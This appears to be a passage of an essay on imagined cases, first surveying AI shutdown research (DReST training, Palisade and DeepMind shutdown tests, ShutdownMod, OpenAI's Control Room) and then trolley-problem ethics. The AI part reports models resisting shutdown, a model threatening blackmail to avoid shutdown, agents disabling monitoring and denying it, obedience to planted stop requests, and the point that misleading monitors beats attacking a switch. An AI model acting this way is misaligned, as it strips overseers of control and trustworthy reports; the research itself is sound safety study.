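An agent that remembered its earlier games could alternate between the two lengths. The trainers prevent this by making every game look identical to the agent, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over two games, pressing the button every time earns 1.95, while pressing it half the time earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and his co-authors proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of two or more games chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible for that length. Under POST, random choice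 counts as a lack of preference, so this is the behaviour it requires.

In the 2024 experiments, the agents were very simple and each learned to navigate a single grid, so the results couldn't show whether an agent would stay neutral in a grid it had never seen.

### Grids the agents hadn't seen

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and many more grids. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They compared DReST with a default reward equal to the value of the coins.

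They scored agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, where "available" means available in a game of the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is:

neutrality = −(sum, over all lengths l, of Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l))

With two lengths, this is 0 for an agent that always picks the same one and 1 for an agent that picks each length half the time.

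On the test grids, the default agents scored 0 for neutrality, while the DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. These scores are far from perfect, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75.

Surprisingly, DReST agents were more useful than default agents on grids they hadn't been trained on, scoring 11% higher with PPO (0.742 against 0.667) and 18% higher with A2C. The default agents had been more useful on the training grids, so they had overfitted. Cullen and colleagues suspect that having to act randomly made it harder for the DReST agents to memorize particular grids. If so, other ways of adding randomness to training might have the same effect, and the result provides little support for POST itself.

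In the same paper, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose among written descriptions of what to do in a grid. After DReST training it pressed the delay button in 436 of 1,000 test prompts, while a default model pressed it in all of them. Cullen and colleagues then gave both models 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would raise their expected reward but lower their reward for any given length. The default model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%.

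But 47% is also roughly what one would expect from a model that had only learned to answer such questions at random. A better test needs a case where neutrality and randomness lead to different behaviour.

### Paying to stay on

In later experiments, the team trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered the best and worst ways of spending a short life and a long one. On new kinds of task, both models chose the long life about half the time and almost always picked the best option for the length they chose.

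The team then gave the models 500 prompts of a type that hadn't appeared in training. One option didn't change the chances of early and late shutdown, and the other made late shutdown more likely. As in the paperclip case, the second option had a higher expected score but a lower score whether shutdown came early or late, so an ordinary maximizer should accept the lower scores to influence shutdown and a neutral agent shouldn't.

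| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

A model that had only become more random would have ended up near 0.5. Qwen fell well below that, and Llama started below it and fell further. Neither model had been trained on uncertain situations, so this supports Thornley's prediction that agents trained to satisfy POST will tend to be neutral in those situations too.

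In training, each option led to a definite length and score, while in the test the options led to gambles over lengths. This difference is important because almost everything an agent does in the real world is a gamble of this kind. Otherwise, the test stayed close to the training. Both used short written questions that stated the scores and labelled the options, and the team measured the probability each model gave to each label. Neither the training nor the test required a model to detect on its own that an action would affect its shutdown, or to carry out a plan over many steps.

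The remaining probabilities are also worryingly high. An agent that pays 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities. If agents always took the most likely option, the problem would nearly disappear on these prompts, but they often choose partly at random.

Further tests, each with 200 prompts, suggest that the two models learned somewhat different rules. When influencing shutdown gave a better score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. Llama was reluctant even then, so it seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". That may be the safer mistake, but Thornley's arguments about how neutral agents behave might not apply to an agent with that rule.

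Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training a robust form of POST may be as hard as training good goals, which would make POST useless as a backstop. Thornley expects it to be easier, because trainers can easily observe how long an agent ran and the condition is fairly simple. The team plans to compare how well POST and other conditions generalize to new settings. POST also doesn't by itself stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown. Defenders reply that the easiest way for an agent to build another capable agent is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too.

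### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad thinks that POST imposes a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a delay button, and the agent needs the extra time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets both, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If each coin is worth 1 and the neutral agent can reach one in the short game, it averages 1.5 instead of 2. If the longer game offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5 instead of 100, and the loss would grow without limit as more coins were added.

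The usefulness score doesn't measure any of this. Both agents get a perfect 1 because each collects everything it could in the time it had. So the finding that DReST agents were 11% or 18% more useful doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

Cullen and colleagues knew this when they chose the measure. They agree that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent could do well on that measure only by preferring longer games, and they think such an agent might resist shutdown. Thorstad takes them to be giving up some competence for safety. That fairly describes the gridworlds, where the agent knows exactly how long each choice will let it run.

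Deployed agents don't know this, so, as Thornley argued, they needn't choose at random between stopping and continuing. The drawback should arise mainly when such an agent has to do something to keep running. For example, suppose an agent would have to interrupt its work to renew the lease on its own server. If a lapsed lease counts as shutdown, a neutral agent wouldn't renew it, so somebody else would have to. This seems a much smaller loss than the one in Thorstad's grid, but it would grow as people left agents to run on their own for longer. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents pursue goals when the score doesn't depend on length.

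### Thirteen models and some maths problems

Whether the tax is justified depends partly on how often agents resist shutdown without special training. In the best-known measurement, reported in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested thirteen leading models. As Thorstad describes the set-up, each model solved a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

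OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%.

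Thorstad accepts this as some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but not as evidence that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. The evidence comes from a single task, nothing in that task could harm anybody, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He would count the results for most of the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance.

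Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar task and mainly the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They applied a stricter standard than Palisade and counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure to comply. (Most failures were attempts to hand in answers early, save work, or read the shutdown script.)

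| What people told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Gemini also complied every time when the shutdown message arrived after it had finished the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model resisted because it had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. If it had a drive to survive, it should have resisted when told that a newer model would replace it. To check whether they had overfitted their wording to Gemini, they gave the same instructions to o3 and o4-mini, but not to Grok 4. Neither o3 nor o4-mini resisted in 500 runs.

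The wording transferred to two other models, but only on the same task. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried both in their own version of the task, which suggests that small differences in phrasing matter a lot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work in general. The 1,000 successes also don't rule out rare failures, since a model that resisted once in every 400 runs on average would still have about an 8% chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting.

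A commenter on the post objected that the explanation misses the worrying part of the result. The commenter argued that the models worked out that staying on would help them finish the job, as theorists have long predicted, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. Nanda answered that a model that avoids interruption during one task is different from one that has learned in training to protect itself in general, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

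Both may be right, but the commenter's point matters more for the shutdown problem. None of the theories of shutdown assume that an agent wants to survive. Soares and colleagues' agent interferes with its button because shutdown would affect how well it does its job, and Gemini seems to have had the same reason. A clear instruction solves this only if people foresee the conflict and the agent cares more about the instruction than about the job. In a third of its failures, Gemini also speculated that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so the maths task may be a poor guide to how models behave at work.

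### Interrupting agents at work

A single artificial task is a weak basis for conclusions in either direction. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test by cutting the record off at some point, inserting a request to stop, and seeing what a model does next.

The researchers used 50 records from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs to fix in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of varied command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The requests came in six forms, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget. The researchers inserted each form at ten points in each record and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

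An agent has good reason to suspect a message telling it to abandon its work, since outsiders may plant such messages in the files it reads. The researchers therefore let the models check whether a trusted operator had signed a request. With this check, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

These averages hide large differences. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat it failed in 6.1% of tests overall, but in 18.2% when the request was a plain order to stop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of the work to 6.1% near the end, whereas Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. Results from one task and one kind of request would not have predicted these patterns.

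The researchers also ran the tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid a stop request in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, and the correct response was to keep working.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Didn't stop when asked, with signature check | Didn't stop when asked, without it | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
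| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini looks very compliant in the other columns, but the last column shows that it stopped for almost anybody. Without the check, Qwen ignored strangers, but it also ignored its operators nearly half the time. The simple button model leaves out this problem because it assumes that only the programmers can press the button. A real agent has to work out who is asking, and it can fail by being too obedient as well as by resisting.

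Better identification of genuine requests doesn't prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was told that its budget was almost gone and it must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Rajamanoharan and Nanda identified the same conflict, but here it arises in ordinary programming work and after an explicit order to stop. In about a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, however, the model agreed to stop and then chose the wrong command, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

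One measurement may be a poor guide to another, as the Grok models show. Grok 4 was the most resistant to shutdown in the maths test, while Grok 4.6, a later model in the series, was among the most compliant in this one. Because both the model and the test changed, the results don't show which change caused the difference.

Models may also behave well because they recognize that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as the 0.81 they gave records of real use. The SWE-chat figures are therefore the most informative of the three about real work.

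ShutdownMod covers only the first part of the shutdown problem, whether an agent stops when someone asks. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. An experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025 did leave room for such manipulation. In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

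All the goals in ShutdownMod also came from the task the model was working on, and agents that have learned bad goals in training may resist shutdown more. An obvious next step is to run such tests on models trained with DReST, and Cullen and colleagues list Terminal-Bench among the environments they want to try.

### Stopping a model from outside

One could also build an off switch that works whatever the agent wants. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a job must request permission each time it needs more output from the model. When someone orders a halt, Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the computers running the model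 refuse its next request. The delay arises because these computers store permissions for a short time before checking again.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every request fails until it works again. This addresses Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent would have an incentive to jam an ordinary shutdown button to keep running, because an agent that disabled Control Room would stop itself. No one has to know the agent's goals, compensate it for being switched off, or train it to be neutral.

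The switch still depends on someone deciding to use it. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job directly. An agent trying to keep running would do better to mislead the monitors than to attack the switch. Control Room can't stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers, and halting output doesn't undo what an agent has already done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, accordingly presents monitoring as one of several layers, alongside isolating models during research and testing their alignment before staff use them.

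Neither an external switch nor POST ensures that an agent will leave safety measures alone when it has some other reason to change them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to disable monitoring. One switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and the other removed a monitoring tool and then denied it. Neither case involved a shutdown button, and a test of only whether agents stop when asked wouldn't have caught either agent.

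## Did trolley cases yield moral principles that hold elsewhere?

Foot used the runaway tram as one of many illustrations in her essay on abortion, whereas the shutdown button was a small model of the problem its designers wanted to solve. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (Dowding, 2022) counts 25 imaginary cases in Foot's 6,500-word essay, including a leaking tap, a starving beggar and a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave.

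### Foot's quarrel with double effect

Foot's target was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used to decide when a doctor may end a pregnancy. The doctrine distinguishes harm that a person intends, as an end or a means, from harm that they only foresee. It sometimes permits causing a foreseen harm when it would be wrong to intend that harm. Under the doctrine, a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the foetus will die, but may not crush a child's skull during labour, even if the mother will otherwise die.

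The doctrine of double effect seems to explain why the tram driver may steer towards one workman while the judge may not frame an innocent man. If the workman found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver wouldn't climb down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs the innocent man to die. Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but two of her other cases count against the doctrine.

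In one, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect and of no use to anyone, yet making the gas seems wrong. In the other, water is rising in the cave, and the fat man's head is inside, so he will drown with everybody else unless his companions blast him out with dynamite. Foot thought they may do it, since he will die in any case, and thought the same about a pregnancy in which only the mother can be saved. The doctrine forbids both. (She made fun of potholers who might plead that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces.)

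She replaced the doctrine with a distinction between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. This distinction explains why the hospital may not make the gas, and why doctors should withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs all of it when five others need a fifth each. Making the gas would injure one person to help five, whereas giving out the drug only involves choosing whom to help. Elizabeth Anscombe disputed the verdict about the drug in a reply to Foot's essay in the same journal. If the doctor gives it all to one patient, she argued, none of the other five can complain of being wronged, because none was owed it.

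The distinction gave only a conditional answer on abortion. In general one may not kill an innocent person to rescue another, so if a foetus has the rights of a child, a doctor may not kill it to save the mother when it would otherwise live. Foot didn't claim to have settled whether a foetus has those rights.

### A surgeon with a guilty conscience

If the bystander may throw the switch, killing one is not always worse than letting five die. Dowding notes that Thomson also attacked Foot's distinction with a case in which both options involve killing. A surgeon has poisoned five patients because they named him in their wills. He now repents, but each of them needs an organ transplant, and the only source of organs is a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up. The surgeon will have killed five people if he does nothing, but only one if he cuts up the young man. The tram driver may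 turn because killing five is worse than killing one, and the same reasoning seems to favour the operation, but Thomson thought the surgeon plainly must not operate.

Foot could reply that her principle covers only a choice between killing five here and now and killing one here and now. Thomson had no objection to this version, but asked why the present tense should matter so much. The restriction isn't absurd, since the surgeon's crime is partly in the past. But his case created the need for it, and it doesn't help with the bystander.

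### The loop

Thomson then considered Kant's idea that one must never treat people merely as means. The surgeon uses the young man's body, while the bystander has no use for the workman on the side track. To test whether an agent uses someone, she imagined that the person had vanished just before the agent acted. If the agent could then no longer save the five, saving them would involve using that person. Without the young man, the surgeon has no organs, and without the large man on the footbridge, nothing would stop the trolley. Without the workman on the side track, the bystander can still save the five.

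Thomson's loop case is a problem for this principle. In it, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line, so a trolley sent along it would reach the five from the other direction if the workman on it weren't heavy enough to stop it. If he vanished, turning the trolley would save nobody, so by her test the bystander uses him. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about this case than about the original, but she judged that the bystander may still turn the trolley, because the extra track can't make a major moral difference. She concluded that the wrong of using people can't explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

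This argument relies on the rule of thumb that small changes don't matter, which Williamson blames for many false verdicts. The extra track is short, but it changes the workman from someone who happens to be in the way into the means of saving the five. Someone who already accepts the means principle can reasonably say that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley here.

Thomson herself proposed that one may make an existing threat fall on fewer people instead of more, which she called a "distributive exemption", as long as the means don't themselves infringe a right of the person it falls on. One may therefore turn a trolley onto another track, which in itself infringes nobody's rights, but not topple a man off a footbridge, which infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. The proposal also applies in hospitals. If poisonous fumes are drifting towards a room of five patients,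 one may deflect them towards a room of one. But if a ceiling is about to fall on the five, one may not hold it up with a pump that gives off such fumes, because the fumes would be a new threat.

Thomson then had to adjust her proposal. In one variant, the large man is leaning on a low handrail, and wobbling the rail would tip him over. Wobbling a handrail infringes no one's rights, so Thomson defined the means more strictly, to include everything one has to succeed in doing by wobbling it. In another variant, the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the workman on the side track. Using the file infringes one of the workman's rights, but some people told Thomson that the bystander clearly may go ahead. She therefore considered counting only especially stringent rights.

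Thomson admitted that she did not find it clear why only redirecting threats should be exempt. She argued for the exemption partly on the grounds that it allowed the acts that intuition allows and ruled out the ones that intuition rules out. Since the exemption was made to fit those intuitions, its agreement with them gives us little reason to trust it on a new kind of case.

### Turntables, parties and tractors

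Frances Kamm found such a case. Five people in the path of a trolley are sitting on a large turntable. Nobody can redirect the trolley, but a bystander can swing the turntable out of its way. Turning it will start a rockslide that kills one person. Kamm judged turning it permissible, although the rocks are a new threat and the trolley never threatens the person they kill.

Her alternative, developed in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), is roughly that a harm may be permissible if it comes from the greater good itself, or from something that amounts to that good, but not if it comes from a mere means to it. When the trolley moves away from the five, they are thereby out of danger, and the same movement kills the one. The hospital's gas, by contrast, is only a means of curing the five, and making it kills the other patient.

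To handle the loop case, Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting because an effect will occur from acting in order to produce it. She imagines someone who wants to give a party but won't do it if she has to clean up alone. The host goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, but she doesn't give the party in order to make them feel indebted. In the same way, the bystander in the loop case may turn the trolley because it will hit the workman, without turning it in order to hit him.

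The distinction is real, and the party example makes it plausible, but it needs a limit so that it doesn't permit too much. Kamm thinks turning the trolley is wrong in her tractor case, where the body of the person on the side track would also stop a tractor heading for the five. She treats the loop differently because the danger from behind arises only once the bystander has turned the trolley. In a second tractor case, which Powers also describes, the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor, so the death of the one plays no part in saving anyone.

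By 2022, the index to one of Kamm's books listed 25 trolley cases, by Powers's count, and many had variations and sub-variations. Dowding also found 25 imaginary cases in the whole of Foot's essay, but these ranged over caves, mobs, hospitals and shipwrecks, so a principle that fitted them had at least been tested on several kinds of problem.

Kamm has an argument that doesn't depend on the latest variant. She holds that people have a higher moral status if others may not harm them in certain ways, even to prevent more such harm. That supports some limit on sacrificing one person for others, but it doesn't obviously justify putting the limit between the two tractor cases.

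### Thomson changes her mind

In her Tanner Lectures, Kamm compares the theorist to a detective who asks who did it and how. Most principles proposed since 1985 address how the deaths are caused. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson returned to whether it matters who turns the trolley, and withdrew the verdict those principles were meant to explain, that a bystander may turn it.

Thomson gave the bystander a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. He may decline, because morality doesn't require anybody to give up his life in this way. But if he declines, he can't decently turn the trolley onto the workman instead. Simkulet (2023) describes this in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* as forcing the workman to make a sacrifice that the bystander was unwilling to make himself. Thomson then argued that the same holds in the original case,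 where there is no third track. A bystander who wouldn't sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger, so he must leave the switch alone. The driver's position is different because he will kill five people if he doesn't steer, so Foot's explanation works after all.

The step from three options to two is the weak point, because a bystander who cannot sacrifice himself isn't refusing to do so, and some bystanders would have been willing. Graham argues in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* that Thomson's new position is mistaken, and most philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey still favoured turning the trolley. Even so, philosophers had spent 23 years revising principles to fit a verdict that its best-known advocate then gave up. If Thomson was right in 2008, the distributive exemption fitted a mistaken verdict.

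### The additive fallacy

Every step in this sequence compares two cases that are supposed to differ in a single respect. The theorist concludes that this difference matters in general if people judge the cases differently, and that it doesn't if they judge them alike. Shelly Kagan objected to both inferences in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), arguing that they assume each factor makes its own fixed contribution to the rightness or wrongness of an act, and that these contributions add up.

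A pair of cases from James Rachels (1975) illustrates the problem. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, finds that his cousin has slipped and is drowning, and watches. The two men seem equally bad, which Rachels took as evidence that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But in an example from Foot, sending poisoned food to starving people seems much worse than sending nothing. If killing rather than letting die always makes an act worse by the same amount, at least one of these judgements is wrong. If the amount can depend on other factors, both may be right. Rachels's cases could then hide a difference that matters elsewhere, just as testing only rectangles of zero height would hide the effect of width on area.

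Thomson was justified in using the bystander case against the claim that killing one is always worse than letting five die. But she also inferred that the difference between killing and letting die couldn't explain why the surgeon must not operate. It might explain this if killing matters more when the agent needs the victim's body than when he diverts something already on its way. The same reply applies to the loop case, since being used might matter on an operating table but not on a railway. Foot had been more careful, writing that letting someone die is sometimes as bad as killing them, for instance when a man starves his aged relatives.

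One problem with this reply is that it lets a theorist answer almost any counterexample by saying that a factor matters in one case but not in another. Applying a lesson from trolley cases to a hospital would also require a rule for how the factors combine, and none of the principles so far includes a general one.

### What happens when nobody is certain to die?

In *What Does Matter?* (2012), Barbara Fried objected that the trolley cases leave out risk, since each act in them has a known outcome for known people. Most of the harm people do to strangers comes from driving, building, manufacturing and prescribing, where nobody knows in advance who will be hurt or whether anyone will. Fried thinks principles drawn from trolley cases give little guidance about such risks.

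Suppose a million people each do something that has a one in a million chance of killing a stranger. On average, one stranger dies. If a principle against killing the innocent covers any risk of death, it forbids all these acts, along with most of ordinary life, but if it covers only certain death, it forbids none of them. The theorist has to choose a threshold or some way of weighing risks against benefits, and verdicts about trolley cases in which death is certain don't help with that choice.

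Foot deliberately left out risk so that she could test whether intention matters in itself. She thought the driver and the judge differed partly in probability, because the workman might survive and the framed man couldn't be allowed to, so she had to hold the probabilities equal. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, takes up the same question and denies that any intrinsic difference remains between attacking someone directly and harming them as a side effect. On this view, people rightly distrust direct attacks because such attacks nearly always harm their victims and seldom do the promised good, and they carry that distrust into stories where the good is stipulated to be certain.

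So Fried's objection counts against applying a principle drawn from trolley cases directly to decisions about road safety or a new drug, though it doesn't discredit the cases as tests of a single factor. For the reason Kagan gave, how much a factor matters when the outcomes are certain may be a poor guide to how much it matters when the chance of harm is tiny.

### Strange cases and ordinary life

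Wilkenfeld (2020), in *Moral understanding and moral illusions*, argues that people who ignore far-fetched cases may understand ethics better than people who study them. He defines understanding a subject as having a compact mental representation from which one can efficiently recover useful information. Because our moral intuitions track the truth only roughly, he argues, someone who tries to fit intuitions about every odd case will end up with a complicated representation of something basically simple.

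In *How to use thought experiments*, the blogger drmaciver supports this with chess. Grandmasters memorize positions from real games very well but are no better than average at memorizing randomly scattered pieces, because their expertise is built around typical positions. But drmaciver also thinks Wilkenfeld's argument fails against Foot, because the doctrine of double effect was supposed to hold universally, and one should test a universal claim by looking for weird counterexamples. This seems right, and it limits Wilkenfeld's point to the later stage, when theorists used the weird cases to build a replacement for the doctrine.

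Guy Crain's *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023) concerns everyday ethics more directly. Crain uses "trolley method" to mean any use of dilemmas in which an agent has a few fixed options, all of them morally troubling. He argues that the method neglects most of moral life, because ordinary choices rarely involve mass death. He also argues that readers tend to imagine the supposedly anonymous agents as young, fit, male and Western, and that real decisions seldom come with a list of options and known results.

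*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) replies that Crain has mistaken the purpose of trolley cases. Philosophers mostly use them as counterexamples to a particular belief, and a counterexample doesn't have to resemble daily life. A clinical trial doesn't resemble a consultation with a doctor either, but its results improve the doctor's beliefs.

The best example for defenders of trolley cases is Peter Unger's story about Bob, who has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti. A train is about to kill a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the train onto the siding where his car is parked. He lets the child die. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous, including people who thought that nobody has to make large sacrifices for strangers. Although the case is far-fetched, the belief it undermines affects how people budget each month.

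Stoner and Swartwood defend the high stakes by analogy with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Many people think switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98, the contestant should obviously switch, and seeing this helps people find the answer for three. Stoner and Swartwood defend the characters' anonymity by retelling the transplant story with a surgeon called Sara, whose divorce, student loans and strained relationship with her parents don't affect whether she may kill a patient for his organs.

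The reply succeeds for counterexamples but is less convincing about what people may conclude once they have given up the old belief. Anyone can check the Monty Hall answer by playing the game repeatedly and seeing that switching wins about two times in three, but there is no similar way to check that an obligation to save the child in front of Bob extends to a child abroad whom a charity might save. Stoner and Swartwood themselves warn against a careless inference of this kind. Imagining a terrorist who alone knows where a bomb is hidden may convince someone that torture is not wrong in every possible case, but they call it a gross abuse of the example to argue from this that real governments should have torture available. Their defence therefore supports Thomson's use of the bystander against Foot much better than it supports her distributive exemption.

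### Two pilots

War is a good test of the principles because people kill both as a means and as a side effect there, and our judgements about those killings don't depend on trolleys. Dowding traces the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as the death isn't intended and the force isn't excessive. Anscombe was already applying the doctrine to the bombing of cities before Foot wrote about the tram, so its success in war can't be credited to the trolley cases. Thomson's vanishing test, however, is a newer version of the means principle that she didn't design for bombing, so war can test whether it generalizes.

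Two hypothetical pilots fly raids that would shorten a war by the same amount. One bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that 100 people who live nearby will die. The other bombs a town to kill 100 people and frighten their government into surrender. Only the second pilot uses the people he kills, since his raid would achieve nothing if the town were empty, while the first would work just as well if nobody lived near the factory. Most people judge the second raid to be worse, and international law draws a similar line. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that covers international wars forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but permits attacks on military targets unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) links the trolley problem to this contrast between intended and foreseen civilian deaths, and reports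 that the American military academy at West Point teaches it.

The vanishing test also improves on Aquinas's condition, which seems to rule out deliberately shooting an attacker dead even when nothing less will stop him. Under the test, the defender doesn't use the attacker, because she would be safe if he vanished. She would be using a passer-by if she pulled him in front of her as a shield. Warren Quinn drew much the same distinction in 1989, between harming people to remove an obstacle they present and harming them to profit from their presence.

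The vanishing test also withstands an objection from Jonathan Bennett. He pointed out that the second pilot doesn't strictly need the residents to die, only to seem dead until the war is over, so the pilot could use the potholers' excuse and claim that he doesn't intend their deaths. That excuse doesn't help him under the test, which depends only on whether he needs the residents there.

The means principle leaves other questions about killing in war open. It doesn't specify how many deaths near the factory would be too many, and neither does the law's word "excessive". It also doesn't settle who has lost the right not to be killed. In one case, a gust of wind blows an innocent man down a well towards a woman at the bottom, who can survive only by destroying him with a ray gun. She wouldn't be using him as a means, but philosophers still disagree about whether she may do it. Powers notes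 that theorists of self-defence now revise their principles in response to increasingly complex cases, much as trolley theorists do. The Philosophical Salon attacks "Trolleyology" in the ethics of war and objects to "God's-eye judgements" about who is liable to be killed, which require information that soldiers rarely have.

Another of Kamm's cases has the same structure as the loop case but is set in war. Bombing a munitions factory is worthwhile only if the enemy doesn't rebuild it. The raid will also kill children who live nearby, and their parents will be too grief-stricken to rebuild. If the children had vanished beforehand without causing any grief, the raid would have been pointless, so by Thomson's test the pilot uses them. Under the doctrine of triple effect, he may bomb the factory because the parents will grieve, as long as he doesn't do it in order to make them grieve.

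## Do judgements about trolleys predict what people or machines do?

Psychologists have used answers to trolley cases to explain how people make moral choices, and engineers have looked to them for guidance on what machines should do. Both uses assume that the answers also apply to real situations. If that assumption is false, the principles drawn from trolley cases could still be correct, because a principle can be correct even if nobody acts on it.

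In *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), the philosopher James Wilson distinguishes two ways an imagined case can mislead. A case is internally valid to the extent that readers can judge it confidently and without bias, so that their judgement bears on the principle being tested. It is externally valid to the extent that the result also holds outside the case.

Philosophers leave names, ages and histories out of trolley cases so that nothing distracts from the choice between one life and five. Furman (2021), in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*, warns that removing such details can also remove something essential. A scientist who strikes matches in an airless chamber, to exclude every distraction, will conclude that matches don't burn. The ticking-bomb case leaves out the fact that people under torture often give false information. Furman's example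 is an American pilot who told his Japanese interrogators, around August 1945, that the United States meant to drop atomic bombs on Kyoto and Tokyo.

### Which case comes first?

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested internal validity by giving professional philosophers the same moral scenarios in different orders. People who judged a case like the footbridge first were more likely to rate a case like the switch the same way. Order affected the philosophers about as much as academics in other fields and non-academics. It also changed how many philosophers went on to endorse general principles, including the doctrine of double effect.

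In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or were experts on it, were just as susceptible.

Order doesn't explain the whole difference between the two verdicts, because many people judge the cases differently whichever comes first. But trolley theorists set out to explain that difference, and Thomson's 1985 paper presents the switch before the footbridge, the order that makes the difference larger. A philosopher working alone has met the cases in only one order, and so can't average out the effect as a psychologist can by randomizing the order.

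### Realism

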